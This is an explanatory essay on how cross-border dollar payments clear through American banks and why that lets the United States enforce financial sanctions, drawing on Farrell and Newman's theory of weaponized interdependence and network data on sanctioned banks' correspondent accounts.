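# Weaponized interdependence and the dollar clearing chokepoint

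## How money crosses borders and what financial sanctions are

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over central points in an economic network to watch or coerce others who depend on that network. International payments in US dollars are a prominent case. Most of them pass through accounts at a few large banks in the United States, which are subject to American law, and many of the payment instructions travel over one messaging network, SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. The US government can therefore learn a good deal about trade between other countries, and it can shut foreign banks out of dollar payments even when they have no office in the United States.

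All of this depends on foreign banks keeping their dollars in accounts at American banks.

### One payment on five sets of books

A bank in Azerbaijan that wants to send dollars to a bank in Belarus needs a bank in between if neither has an account with the other. The usual arrangement is correspondent banking, which the Bank for International Settlements, in *Correspondent banking* (2016), defines as one bank, the correspondent, holding deposits that belong to other banks, the respondents, and making payments for them. The account that holds a respondent's deposit is called a correspondent account.

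The two banks have different names for that account. EnterpriseAM, an Egyptian business publication, gives the example of a Cairo bank that keeps dollars at a bank in New York. The Cairo bank calls the account its nostro ("our account at your bank") and records the balance as an asset, while the New York bank calls it a vostro ("your account at our bank") and records the same balance as a debt.

The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, gives an example of a complete payment. A Belarusian fertilizer producer sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and invoices in dollars. The customer's bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase, and the producer's bank has one at Citibank. JPMorgan and Citibank both have accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Suppose the price is $1 million and the customer already has the dollars in its account in Azerbaijan.

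The importer orders the payment, and its bank takes $1 million off the importer's balance. The bank sends a message to JPMorgan, which takes the same sum off the Azerbaijani bank's account. JPMorgan then pays Citibank through their accounts at the Federal Reserve, which lowers JPMorgan's balance and raises Citibank's. Citibank adds $1 million to the Belarusian bank's account and notifies that bank, which credits the exporter.

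| Whose books | What the institution holds | What the institution owes |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani bank | $1m less at JPMorgan (its nostro) | $1m less to the importer |
| JPMorgan | $1m less at the Federal Reserve | $1m less to the Azerbaijani bank (a vostro) |
| Federal Reserve | No change | $1m less to JPMorgan, $1m more to Citibank |
| Citibank | $1m more at the Federal Reserve | $1m more to the Belarusian bank (a vostro) |
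| Belarusian bank | $1m more at Citibank (its nostro) | $1m more to the exporter |

Apart from fees, the payment makes the importer poorer and the exporter richer but leaves every institution in the table with the same net worth, because its holdings and debts change by the same amount. The Belarusian bank now has a larger claim on Citibank, but no dollars have gone to Minsk. The bank can use that claim only as long as Citibank may lawfully act on it.

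The chain can be shorter than this. If both foreign banks kept their dollars at JPMorgan, JPMorgan could move the money from one account to the other on its own books, and the Federal Reserve would play no part. The chain can also be longer. A small bank with no account in the United States may hold one at a larger bank in its region and reach New York through the larger bank's account. The Bank for International Settlements calls this nested correspondent banking. JPMorgan's customer is then the larger bank, and JPMorgan may know very little about the smaller bank, let alone its clients.

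An Azerbaijani firm and a Belarusian firm would use dollars mostly because everyone else does. EnterpriseAM cites the Federal Reserve's index of international currency use, on which the dollar scores 64.9, the euro 23.9 and the Chinese yuan 3.1.

### Message, clearing and settlement

SWIFT carries messages between banks but holds no deposits and moves no money. Banks founded it in 1973 as a faster and more reliable replacement for telex, and it now connects more than 11,000 institutions, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. In the fertilizer sale, the Azerbaijani bank would normally use SWIFT to send its order to JPMorgan, and Citibank would use it to notify the Belarusian bank. If JPMorgan received the order and did nothing, no balance in the table would change.

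JPMorgan and Citibank each have payments to make to the other on behalf of many customers. Clearing is the exchange and offsetting of these payment orders. If JPMorgan has $10 million in payments to send to Citibank and Citibank has $9 million to send back, JPMorgan can send just the $1 million difference. CHIPS, a privately owned US system, offsets large payments among its member banks, while Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system, processes large payments one at a time.

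Settlement is the final transfer of money, after which JPMorgan no longer owes Citibank anything on this payment. In the table, it is the pair of changes on the Federal Reserve's books.

The message can take a different route from the money, which can make sanctions checks harder. In the serial method, the customer's payment details and the order to move the funds travel together from bank to bank. In the cover method, the Azerbaijani bank sends the details straight to the Belarusian bank and sends JPMorgan a separate order to move the funds. Banks traditionally sent that second order in a plain interbank format that was not designed to carry full details of the importer and exporter. The Bank for International Settlements explains that intermediary banks therefore could not properly check these payments against sanctions lists, and might not realize that the transfer was for a commercial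 payment. In 2009, SWIFT introduced a new format with a compulsory section for those details.

The new format works only if the first bank uses it honestly. A bank that wants to hide a customer can still send the plain interbank order or put false information in the right fields, and the Bank for International Settlements judged it almost impossible for an intermediary to detect such deliberate deception. An American correspondent sees a lot of information about payments, but it depends on the banks at either end to enter that information truthfully.

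### Sanctions, the OFAC list and blocking

*Sanctions Primer* (Collins-Chase, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, describes sanctions as coercive measures, largely economic, that a government takes against a foreign government, a person or an organization to deter or change conduct it objects to. US law has no single definition of the term. Financial sanctions apply to property, payments and access to banks. The main US office in charge of them is the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

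OFAC publishes several lists. The main one is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List), which covers people, companies, banks, ships and aircraft. Collins-Chase reports that it had 912 individuals and entities at the end of 2000 and 9,421 in October 2021. The Becker Friedman Institute, which also counts vessels, now puts the figure at nearly 20,000. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is also off limits if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if OFAC has never named it.

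The main consequence of being on the SDN List is blocking, the official term for freezing. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a bank must put the blocked person's money into a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States, allow no withdrawals without OFAC's authorization, and report the freeze within ten business days. The blocked person still owns the money but cannot use it.

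If the fertilizer exporter were on the SDN List, JPMorgan, the first American bank to see the exporter's name, would have to freeze the $1 million. It could not process the payment or send the money back to Azerbaijan, because a blocked person would have an interest in it. The importer, which is not sanctioned, would be out $1 million and still not have paid for the fertilizer. It would need a license from OFAC to get the money released.

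A bank rejects a payment, rather than blocking it, when the transaction breaks a prohibition but no blocked person has an interest in the funds. OFAC gives the example of dealings with a sanctioned jurisdiction, such as North Korea, in which no blocked person takes part. The payment does not go ahead, and the bank again files a report.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that apply to US persons and to transactions with a US connection. "US persons" include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone in the country, and American companies and their foreign branches. An early example, which led to OFAC's creation, came in December 1950, when President Truman blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets subject to US jurisdiction after China entered the Korean War. American banks could no longer pay out deposits they held for Chinese owners.

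Primary sanctions can also apply to foreigners if a transaction has a connection to the United States. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gives routing a transaction through New York banks as an example of such a connection (CNAS, 2021). The fertilizer sale has no American buyer, seller or product, but its payment passes through two such banks, JPMorgan and Citibank. OFAC also prohibits foreigners from causing US persons to violate sanctions. The Azerbaijani bank would itself break American rules if it disguised the name of a blocked exporter so that JPMorgan let the payment through.

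Secondary sanctions are threats to penalize foreigners for dealings that have no US connection. In October 2026, during Operation Economic Outcast, a Treasury campaign against Iran's finances, OFAC sanctioned the International Development Bank for Investment and Finance, a bank in Iraq. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) that the legal ground was the bank's operation in the financial sector of Iran's economy. The Treasury also accused the bank of giving Iran access to dollars, and some of those payments may well have passed through American accounts. But the ground OFAC relied on does not require any US connection, and an Iraqi bank can meet it by doing business with Iranians.

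A primary sanction forbids a transaction, and the authorities can punish whoever breaks the rule with civil or criminal penalties. A secondary sanction leaves a foreign bank legally free to go ahead, but, as Collins-Chase puts it, the foreigner has to choose between dealing with the target and keeping the ability to deal within the US financial system. Governments use secondary sanctions when the target has few ties to the American economy, so that an order to Americans alone would not hurt it much. The threat alone is often enough. The Atlantic Council (2019), another Washington think tank, judged that many foreign companies change their behavior before any penalty is imposed.

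Experts do not fully agree on where secondary sanctions begin, partly because OFAC's definition leaves out a similar power. OFAC uses the term only for measures that explicitly target foreigners for specified dealings, but it says most sanctions programs have always let it list a foreigner for giving "material support" to someone already on the list. I doubt the distinction matters much to a bank in Dubai or Istanbul deciding whether to take a customer.

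### Losing an account, being blocked, losing SWIFT

People often confuse these, partly because they can all happen to one bank at once. They are easier to tell apart if we suppose that the Belarusian bank in the example faces only one at a time.

Suppose first that Citibank closes the Belarusian bank's account, perhaps under a government order or because the customer is no longer worth the trouble. Closing the account does not freeze the money in it, so the Belarusian bank can move its balance elsewhere. It can also keep using dollars if another bank will accept it as a customer, though probably through a longer chain of banks outside the United States. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, such a chain means more compliance checks at every link, more money tied up in advance deposits, and, without the Federal Reserve to settle payments, the risk that a bank in the chain fails before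 it pays.

In August 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed a rule that would make American banks end correspondent access for the five United Arab Emirates branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state-owned bank. The bank's Cairo headquarters and its other operations would keep their access. Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) still listed the rule as proposed in early November.

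Blocking is harsher. Citibank would have to freeze the Belarusian bank's balance, and no US person could deal with the bank without permission. Some listings fall in between. OFAC does not freeze the assets of people listed under Executive Order 13608, but American banks must still reject any wire transfer that involves them.

If the Belarusian bank lost SWIFT, it would lose a way of sending and receiving instructions, but it would still own and control its dollars at Citibank. The Bank for International Settlements points out that banks can use SWIFT's message formats over other networks, so the bank could try to reach Citibank by a slower and clumsier route, provided Citibank was willing to act on the messages. A blocked bank that still has SWIFT can send Citibank payment orders, but Citibank is not allowed to carry them out.

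SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative subject to European law, so the United States cannot disconnect a bank from it by adding the bank to OFAC's list. The United States and its allies acted jointly to disconnect some Russian banks in February 2022. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed removing about 60 more Russian banks from the network, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

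Financial sanctions are relevant to AI because an agreement to limit AI development would face a similar problem. A government or company that broke the limits would still want chips, equipment, financing and services from others, many of whom might be willing to sell. The agreement would need a way to make those third parties refuse, and dollar sanctions have made banks refuse customers for decades.

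## The theory that control of network hubs gives states power

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman give the best-known explanation of why dollar sanctions reach so far. Firms build international networks for their own convenience, and these networks tend to run through a few hubs. Every hub is on some state's territory or under some state's law. If that state also has suitable laws and agencies, it can use the hub to watch other countries or cut them off, even though nobody built the hub for that purpose.

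### Why networks grow hubs

A network is a set of nodes (here, banks) and the ties between them (here, correspondent accounts). If banks picked their correspondents at random, most would have a similar number of ties. Farrell and Newman give several reasons why ties in real networks are distributed far more unequally.

One is the network effect, which means that a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. SWIFT grew this way. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, developed a messaging system and hoped to sell it to other banks. European banks and First National City's American competitors worried about depending on a rival, so a group of them built SWIFT as a cooperative. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it had users in more than 200 countries, and any bank that left would have lost its easiest way of reaching nearly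 all the others. A competitor now has to offer something better and also persuade many banks to switch at about the same time.

Another reason is preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to link to nodes that already have many ties. Farrell and Newman take this idea from the physicists Barabási and Albert, in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, published in 1999. In the physicists' model, new nodes join one after another, and the probability that a newcomer links to node $i$ is

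$$\Pi(k_i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of ties node $i$ already has and the sum runs over all existing nodes. A bank with 30 ties is three times as likely to attract the newcomer as a bank with 10. Over time the number of ties grows as

$$k_i(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{0.5},$$

where $m$ is the number of ties each newcomer makes and $t_i$ is the step at which node $i$ joined. Suppose each newcomer makes one tie. After 10,000 steps, the formula gives about 100 ties to a node that joined at the first step, 10 to a node that joined at step 100, and one to the latest arrival. The older nodes don't have to be any better than the younger ones.

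Barabási and Albert also tested whether the model needed both growth and a preference for well-connected nodes. Highly connected nodes almost disappeared when new nodes linked to existing ones with equal probability. When they kept the preference but added no new nodes, links accumulated until every node was connected to every other.

Barabási and Albert used data on film actors, web pages, scientific citations and the power grid of the western United States, but none from banking. Researchers often treat an unequal network as evidence of preferential attachment, but *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that the mechanism also produces many other features, and its networks differ significantly from random ones with the same distribution of ties. The fact that a few banks have most of the correspondent accounts therefore tells us little about how those banks got them. This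 isn't a serious problem for Farrell and Newman's argument, which only requires the networks to be very unequal and hard to change once they exist.

Many of the hubs are American, which Farrell and Newman attribute mostly to timing. In their account, American and other Western firms led innovation when the latest wave of globalization began, and the early leaders kept their advantage.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, suggests that other governments didn't see the danger of letting their banks become so dependent on hubs under foreign control, partly because private firms and nonprofits had built the networks. Washington was also slow to see how it could use the hubs. Treasury officials resisted the first steps toward financial sanctions because they thought such measures would be counterproductive. Drezner thinks potential users have been warier of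 joining energy and transport networks because governments have a more visible role in them.

### Ten banks and one hub

Suppose ten banks each have an account at the same hub and none has an account with any of the others. A payment between any two of them has to go through the hub, so the hub can see the payments between all $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ pairs of banks. If it closes one bank's account, that bank can no longer exchange payments with any of the other nine.

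If there is no hub and every bank has a direct link to every other, each bank sees only its own nine links. If one bank refuses to deal with a target, the target loses one link but can still pay everyone, because any of the other eight banks can pass its payments along. The target is isolated only if all nine refuse.

| | Everyone connects through one hub | Everyone connects directly |
|---|---|---|
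| Links the network needs | 10 | 45 |
| Pairs that the best-placed institution can watch | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |
| Refusals needed to isolate one bank | 1 | 9 |

Banks like hubs because a network with a hub needs far fewer links, as the first row shows, and the difference grows quickly with size. A network of 11,000 institutions, about as many as SWIFT connects, has roughly 60 million pairs. With only direct links, each institution would see about 0.02 percent of these pairs, while a single hub would still see them all.

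A bank's number of ties is a poor guide to this kind of power. In the direct network each bank has nine ties, almost as many as the hub's ten, but no other pair of banks needs it as a go-between. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster 2021), a review of a book on the theory, identifies the relevant measure as betweenness centrality, which is how far a node acts as a broker between others that have no direct connection. The hub lies between all 45 pairs of banks. Preferential attachment explains why some nodes collect many ties. Such nodes often lie between many others too, but they gain little power over those that can easily go around them.

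Most real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose two countries each have one hub, and every bank has an account at both. Each government can watch only the payments that go through its own hub. A bank cut off from one hub can use the other, so the two governments would have to act together to isolate it.

### Two effects and two conditions

The panopticon effect is the information a state gains because other people's transactions pass through a hub it controls. Farrell and Newman named it after Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a design for a building in which one or a few people could watch everyone else. They define the chokepoint effect as the power to deny others the use of a hub or penalize them for using it.

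Both effects are older than electronic payments. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Harold James on Britain before the First World War, when London was the hub of world trade, finance and insurance. British military planners could therefore see where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt the flow. Britain also had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and it made extensive plans to use this against its adversaries' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless technology so that it would not have to depend on British undersea cables.

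The two effects can conflict. A state can secretly watch a hub's traffic for years while its targets keep using the hub. But excluding a target is hard to hide, cuts off information from that target, and gives others a reason to look for another route.

A state needs two things to use either effect. The first is jurisdiction over the hub, either because the hub's offices or equipment are on its territory or because its law binds the hub's operator. The second is domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction, such as a law that lets officials demand records or an agency that can order a bank to close an account. Norms matter as well as formal rules, because a government may have promised its own citizens or companies not to interfere. A state may have suitable institutions for surveillance but not for exclusion, or the reverse.

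| State's position | What the theory predicts | Farrell and Newman's example |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction, with institutions for both surveillance and exclusion | Both effects | The United States and its allies over SWIFT, when they agree |
| Jurisdiction, with institutions for surveillance only | Panopticon effect only | The United States over the internet |
| Jurisdiction, with divided institutions | Little use of either effect | The European Union in finance |
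| No jurisdiction over the hub | Neither effect | Most countries |
| No hub in the market | Nobody gets either effect | The international oil market |

The European Union shows the effect of lacking the second condition. Although SWIFT is Belgian, the EU had no counterpart to OFAC, and Farrell and Newman found that it could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, with prodding from Washington. In data privacy, where the EU has strong institutions, it has been able to pressure foreign companies.

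### SWIFT and the internet as tests

Farrell and Newman tested the theory on two networks in which the United States had a strong position but its relevant domestic institutions differed. If American power came simply from the size of the American market or military, it should have looked much the same in both networks.

Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to be able to use SWIFT both to monitor payments and to cut off access, as long as the allies agreed. The evidence up to 2012 fits this well. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's payment data, which was easier because SWIFT had a duplicate data center in Virginia. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have acted without that pressure, and that Washington might have struggled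 to force the disconnection alone against concerted European opposition.

The theory has more trouble explaining the events of 2018. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to restore the SWIFT restrictions, and the EU resisted. SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, although it said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The United States seems to have used the chokepoint without its allies' consent. The theory could still explain this if the threat of sanctions against SWIFT counted as a kind of jurisdiction. That is reasonable, but it makes the first condition much looser than requiring the hub to be on a state's territory or under its law.

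The internet's hubs were at least as concentrated. Farrell and Newman report that about 300 cables carried 97 percent of internet traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handled a huge share of the world's data. American law let the government force technology companies to hand over records about foreigners, which it did under the PRISM program. The government had no similar way to make those companies cut off foreign countries. As the theory predicts, the United States monitored much of the internet's traffic but made little use of exclusion.

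Farrell and Newman give two explanations for that restraint. American officials lacked the institutions, and several administrations believed that an open internet was good for American business and for democracy abroad. Either reason could have produced the same behavior, so we can't tell from this case how much the missing institutions mattered.

The restraint wasn't complete, either. Stuster takes the example of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, from a chapter by Natasha Tusikov. Under American pressure, payment companies stopped handling its funding, it lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. WikiLeaks is a far smaller target than a country, but the episode suggests informal pressure on companies can sometimes replace formal powers.

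Farrell and Newman call their two cases a plausibility probe, a first check on whether the theory is worth pursuing. Comparing the cases provides evidence against the idea that market size explains everything, but much weaker evidence about how often a state that meets both conditions will succeed.

### What earlier theories left out

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examined how a country could turn trade into political power and compared his theory with Germany's trading methods in the preceding years. A small country might sell 60 percent of its exports to a large neighbor that gets only 2 percent of its imports from the small country. Stopping that trade would seriously hurt the small country but barely affect the large one, so the small country has good reason to keep its neighbor happy. It can reduce that pressure by finding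 other buyers.

Hirschman paid little attention to finance because international financial markets, as the economist Barry Eichengreen notes in a column on interest.co.nz, had fallen into disarray in the 1930s and were inactive when he was writing.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye later extended the idea of unequal dependence beyond trade. In *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of their book *Power and Interdependence*, they argued that a country's vulnerability depends on what alternatives it has and how much they cost. If one country can replace its oil imports more cheaply than another, it is less vulnerable to a cutoff. Farrell and Newman object that this work concentrated on pairs of countries. Keohane and Nye did accept, as a first approximation, that the United States was the hub of a global network, but they thought there were several possible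 hubs and expected the inequalities to shrink as the gaps in the network filled in. Farrell and Newman expect the inequalities to last because newcomers keep connecting to existing hubs.

A theory of dependence between pairs of countries would not explain American power over the fertilizer sale from Belarus to Azerbaijan. The two firms don't use the American market, so closing it to them would do little, but the United States can still stop their payment at JPMorgan. Finding another fertilizer supplier wouldn't help the Azerbaijani importer if American sanctions blocked the importer's bank and the new supplier also wanted dollars. Drezner argues more generally that countries have more ways to escape dependence on one partner than dependence on a whole network.

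A government imposing ordinary trade sanctions needs other countries to join in, because otherwise the target can turn to what sanctions scholars call a black knight, a country willing to support it. Drezner argues that control of a hub reduces both the need for allies and the risk of a black knight, since a single state can act alone and a rival power would find it extremely difficult to build a competing network.

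A bank that depends on a hub is still vulnerable in Keohane and Nye's sense, because its alternatives are poor. Farrell and Newman add an explanation of why the alternatives are poor for nearly everyone at once, and of which states can take advantage.

Farrell and Newman acknowledge a debt to Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, and her idea of structural power, the power to shape the framework within which other states and firms have to operate in security, production, finance and knowledge. Structural power is broader than control of a hub. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, for example, borrowers around the world may have to pay more for dollars, even though nobody in Washington is trying to coerce them. Farrell and Newman focus on deliberate acts against particular targets, and their theory allows for a government to leave a powerful position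 unused. Drezner notes that the United States was central to world capital markets long before its government embraced financial sanctions.

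## How dollars are cleared, and what a bank loses when it is cut off

A state gains little power from controlling a hub that banks can easily avoid, so the strength of American financial sanctions depends on how hard it is to pay in dollars without an American bank. It is hard but possible, since some dollar payments never reach New York and a minority of sanctioned banks keep a dollar account somewhere. But these routes mostly run through other banks that need to clear dollars in New York for their own business.

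### CHIPS and Fedwire

CHIPS belongs to The Clearing House, a company owned by banks (Payments Dive, 2026). It had only 42 participants in April 2026, down from 52 in 2011, although the average daily value of its payments grew from $1.6 trillion in 2011 to $2.0 trillion in 2025 (The Clearing House, *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics*, 2026). Some participants are American branches of foreign banks. These banks can clear their own dollars, but only through an office that must obey American law.

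The twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks run Fedwire. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Services*, banks and certain other financial institutions can use it if they have an account at a Reserve Bank, and about 7,300 participants made transfers in 2008. Federal Reserve Financial Services, the Reserve Banks' payments business, put the daily value of transfers at more than $4.7 trillion in July 2025. A Federal Register notice (2025) sets the maximum for one transfer at a cent below $10 billion. The average transfer in 2025 was $5.3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets*.

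| | CHIPS | Fedwire |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Clearing House, a bank-owned company | The Federal Reserve Banks |
| Who can use it | 42 member banks | Institutions with a Reserve Bank account, in the thousands |
| Average daily value | $2.014 trillion in 2025; $2.213 trillion in early 2026 | More than $4.7 trillion |
| Average payment in 2025 | $3.2 million | $5.3 million |
| Method | Offsets payments against each other | Settles each payment separately and in full |

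These totals don't measure how much money American sanctions could stop. Both include domestic payments, such as the purchase of an office building in Chicago. They also overlap, because CHIPS members use Fedwire to pay money into CHIPS and take it out.

Dollar payments are more concentrated than the number of institutions on Fedwire suggests. In 2021 the 100 largest American depository institutions originated 99.3 percent of wire transfers by value, according to the Federal Reserve's *Notes on the Top 100 Data, DFIPS (CY 2015-2022)*. A foreign bank that the big American banks turn away could in theory apply to thousands of smaller ones, but few of those are likely to have much experience with foreign banks, and all of them have to follow the same sanctions rules.

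### Netting among three banks

Offsetting, or netting, also works among more than two banks. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $100 million, B owes Bank C $90 million, and C owes A $80 million. The three payments total $270 million.

| | Has to pay | Will receive | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $100m | $80m | Owes $20m |
| Bank B | $90m | $100m | Gets $10m |
| Bank C | $80m | $90m | Gets $10m |

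Bank A can settle all three payments by putting in $20 million, half for B and half for C. No two of these banks owe each other money in both directions, so netting in pairs would save nothing, and someone has to look at all three payments together to find the saving.

On Fedwire each payment has to go through in full. The banks still don't need $270 million between them, because they can reuse money they receive. If A pays first, B can pay C out of the $100 million it has just received, and C can then pay A, so $100 million is enough. If C pays first, then B, then A, the banks need $190 million, because C has to find $80 million, B $90 million, and A another $20 million on top of the $80 million it got from C. Every bank would rather wait for incoming money before it pays, but if they all wait, no payments go through.

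CHIPS reduces this problem by continuously matching payments. Members deposit some money at the start of the day. A computer searches the waiting payments for groups that largely cancel out, and releases a group when every member in it has enough money in the system to cover its part. Released payments are final. At the end of the day, members settle what remains and withdraw their balances over Fedwire.

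The Clearing House says in *CHIPS® Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026) that banks can settle $2 trillion of payments through CHIPS with about $96 billion, compared with an estimated $442 billion in a system that settles payments one by one. It also says that each dollar of funding supported $26 of payments in 2025, which would put the funding nearer $77 billion. The company is promoting its own product, so the figures are probably best read as a sign that the saving is large.

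Netting also helps explain why it is hard to compete with an established clearing system. Suppose Bank C moves its payments to a new system, which A and B also join so that they can still deal with C. The old system now has only A's $100 million payment to B, so A has to put in the full amount. In the new one, B owes C $90 million and C owes A $80 million, so B has to put in $90 million. The three banks now need $190 million across the two systems, up from $20 million. A new system can still work, but its users have to tie up more cash until it attracts enough payments.

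CHIPS offsets the money banks owe each other, but each payment order keeps its own sender, recipient and amount, so a bank can still pick out one suspicious payment among thousands. It has to do so before releasing the payment, because neither CHIPS nor Fedwire lets a bank simply take the money back afterwards.

### Dollar payments that bypass New York

Some payments don't go through CHIPS or Fedwire, such as those between two foreign banks that both have accounts at JPMorgan. These payments, called book transfers, aren't counted in either system's totals, but JPMorgan still has to check them against the sanctions list.

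A bank outside the United States can also make book transfers in dollars, and Hong Kong has built a payment system on such transfers. The system, US dollar CHATS, opened in 2000 so that banks could settle dollar payments during the Asian working day. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, in effect the territory's central bank, chose HSBC as the settlement institution. Member banks hold dollar accounts at HSBC in Hong Kong, and HSBC settles their payments one at a time by moving money between those accounts.

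Suppose Bank X has $50 million in its account at HSBC and Bank Y has $20 million.

| | Bank X's balance at HSBC | Bank Y's balance at HSBC | Effect in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50m | $20m | None |
| X pays Y $10m | $40m | $30m | None |
| Y pays a supplier in Texas $30m | $40m | Nothing | HSBC's balance falls by $30m |

The first payment involves no American bank. HSBC owes the two banks a total of $70 million before and after, and only the split between them changes. The second payment takes dollars out of the Hong Kong system, so HSBC has to send the money through New York. Dollars that X or Y receives from an American customer also come through New York.

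Hong Kong's banks can pay each other in dollars locally, but they need New York to exchange dollars with the rest of the world. A bank that keeps paying out more dollars than it takes in can borrow from another local bank for a while. Once nobody in Hong Kong has dollars to spare, the bank has to get them from outside, usually through an American bank.

Banks treat a balance at HSBC as dollars because they trust HSBC to turn it into money in New York whenever they ask. If HSBC lost its access there, X and Y would hold claims that they might not be able to use anywhere else. HSBC also has a large American business, so it has good reason to refuse a customer on the OFAC list even when the payment would never leave its Hong Kong books. A small bank with no American business would have less to fear from Washington, but others would also have less reason to trust its dollars.

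Offshore clearing weakens the panopticon effect. No American bank would see X's $10 million payment to Y, so American officials would have to get the details from HSBC or another source. The United States may also have no legal claim over the payment, because its usual claim rests on the use of American banks.

### How Matvos and Neiman measured the dollar network

The most direct evidence on what banks lose under sanctions comes from *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026). Matvos and Neiman combined licensed data on each bank's correspondents, by currency and country, with American, European Union and British sanctions lists from 2021 onward.

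This let them follow each bank's accounts over time. However, the data record which relationships exist, not how much money moves through them. A sanctioned bank that keeps one dollar account might use it for large oil payments or not at all.

The dollar and the euro reach much further than other currencies. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published an earlier version of the study, reports that among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90 percent have one for dollars, 88 percent for euros, 62 percent for pounds and 34 percent for yuan. Chains of dollar or euro correspondents can connect four to five times as many pairs of banks in different countries as yuan chains. They also average about three steps from bank to bank, compared with almost four for yuan chains.

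Matvos and Neiman used PageRank to measure how much of each network depends on a few banks. Google's founders developed PageRank to rank web pages. It gives a bank a high score if many banks connect to it, and a still higher one if those banks are well connected.

A bank's PageRank is its long-run share of the visits made by a walker who starts at a random bank and keeps moving to one of the current bank's correspondents. The walker starts again at a random bank after reaching one that has no correspondents.

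Suppose three small banks have their only dollar accounts at a bank in Vienna, which has its own at a bank in New York. A walk from a small bank visits that bank, Vienna and New York. A walk from Vienna visits Vienna and New York, and one that starts in New York ends there. Walks start at each of the five banks equally often, so five walks make 12 visits on average: three to the small banks, four to Vienna and five to New York.

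| | Banks that hold an account there | Visits in five typical walks | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each small bank | 0 | 1 | 8.3% |
| Vienna bank | 3 | 4 | 33.3% |
| New York bank | 1 | 5 | 41.7% |

Only one bank has an account in New York, but New York still scores highest because the other three depend on it through Vienna. The standard formula also lets the walker jump to a random bank at any step:

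$$PR_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j \to i}\frac{PR_j}{L_j}.$$

Here $PR_i$ is the score of bank $i$, $N$ is the number of banks, and the sum covers every bank $j$ that has an account at $i$. Bank $j$ divides its score equally among its $L_j$ correspondents. The probability of following a link rather than jumping is $d$, often 0.85. The example sets $d$ to 1 and treats a bank without correspondents as if it linked to every bank.

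The ten highest-ranked banks in the dollar network have 77 percent of all PageRank, while the top ten in the euro and yuan networks have 51 and 52 percent. This supports Farrell and Newman's claim that dollar payments depend on a few hubs. It also shows that dollar payments are much more concentrated than euro payments, even though the euro has nearly the same reach.

The 77 percent is a share of network centrality, and these banks may handle more or less than that share of actual payments. PageRank also differs from betweenness centrality, the most important measure of whether a bank can be avoided. Two large New York banks could both have high PageRank scores even though any customer could replace one with the other. If each bank decided for itself whom to serve, neither would have much power to isolate anyone. American sanctions bind both at once, so for this purpose the separate American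 banks act almost like a single hub.

### What designation does to a bank

Before the United States, the EU or Britain put them on a sanctions list, most of the banks in the study had dollar correspondents. Afterwards most did not. The Becker Friedman Institute gives these figures for banks that reported at least one correspondent in any currency:

| | Before designation | After designation |
|---|---|---|
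| Banks with a dollar correspondent | 87% | 28% |
| Banks with a euro correspondent | 85% | 22% |
| Banks with a pound correspondent | 53% | 9% |

The banks that the United States sanctioned lost dollar accounts at European and Asian banks as well as at American ones. This is consistent with the foreign banks fearing for their own access to New York, although some also had to obey European sanctions.

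The accounts that survived were generally worse. The combined PageRank of a typical bank's dollar correspondents fell from about 12 percent before designation to about 3 percent afterwards, mainly because the big American clearing banks had left. Among sanctioned banks that kept some dollar access, payment chains to banks in their five main trading partners typically became about a third longer, for example four steps instead of three.

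Matvos and Neiman describe these surviving routes as longer and more fragile, but the routes still leave a gap in the sanctions. An American bank at the end of such a route may see only its direct customer, a respectable foreign bank. This is one way that about $9 billion of Iranian funds reached American accounts in 2024, according to Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*.

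The 28 percent figure may overstate dollar access because it counts only banks that reported at least one correspondent, which excludes any bank that lost them all. If 100 banks reported correspondents before sanctions and 20 then lost all of theirs, 28 percent of the remaining 80 would be about 22 banks with a dollar correspondent out of the original 100. The figure could also understate access, since a sanctioned bank and its remaining partners have good reason not to disclose an account.

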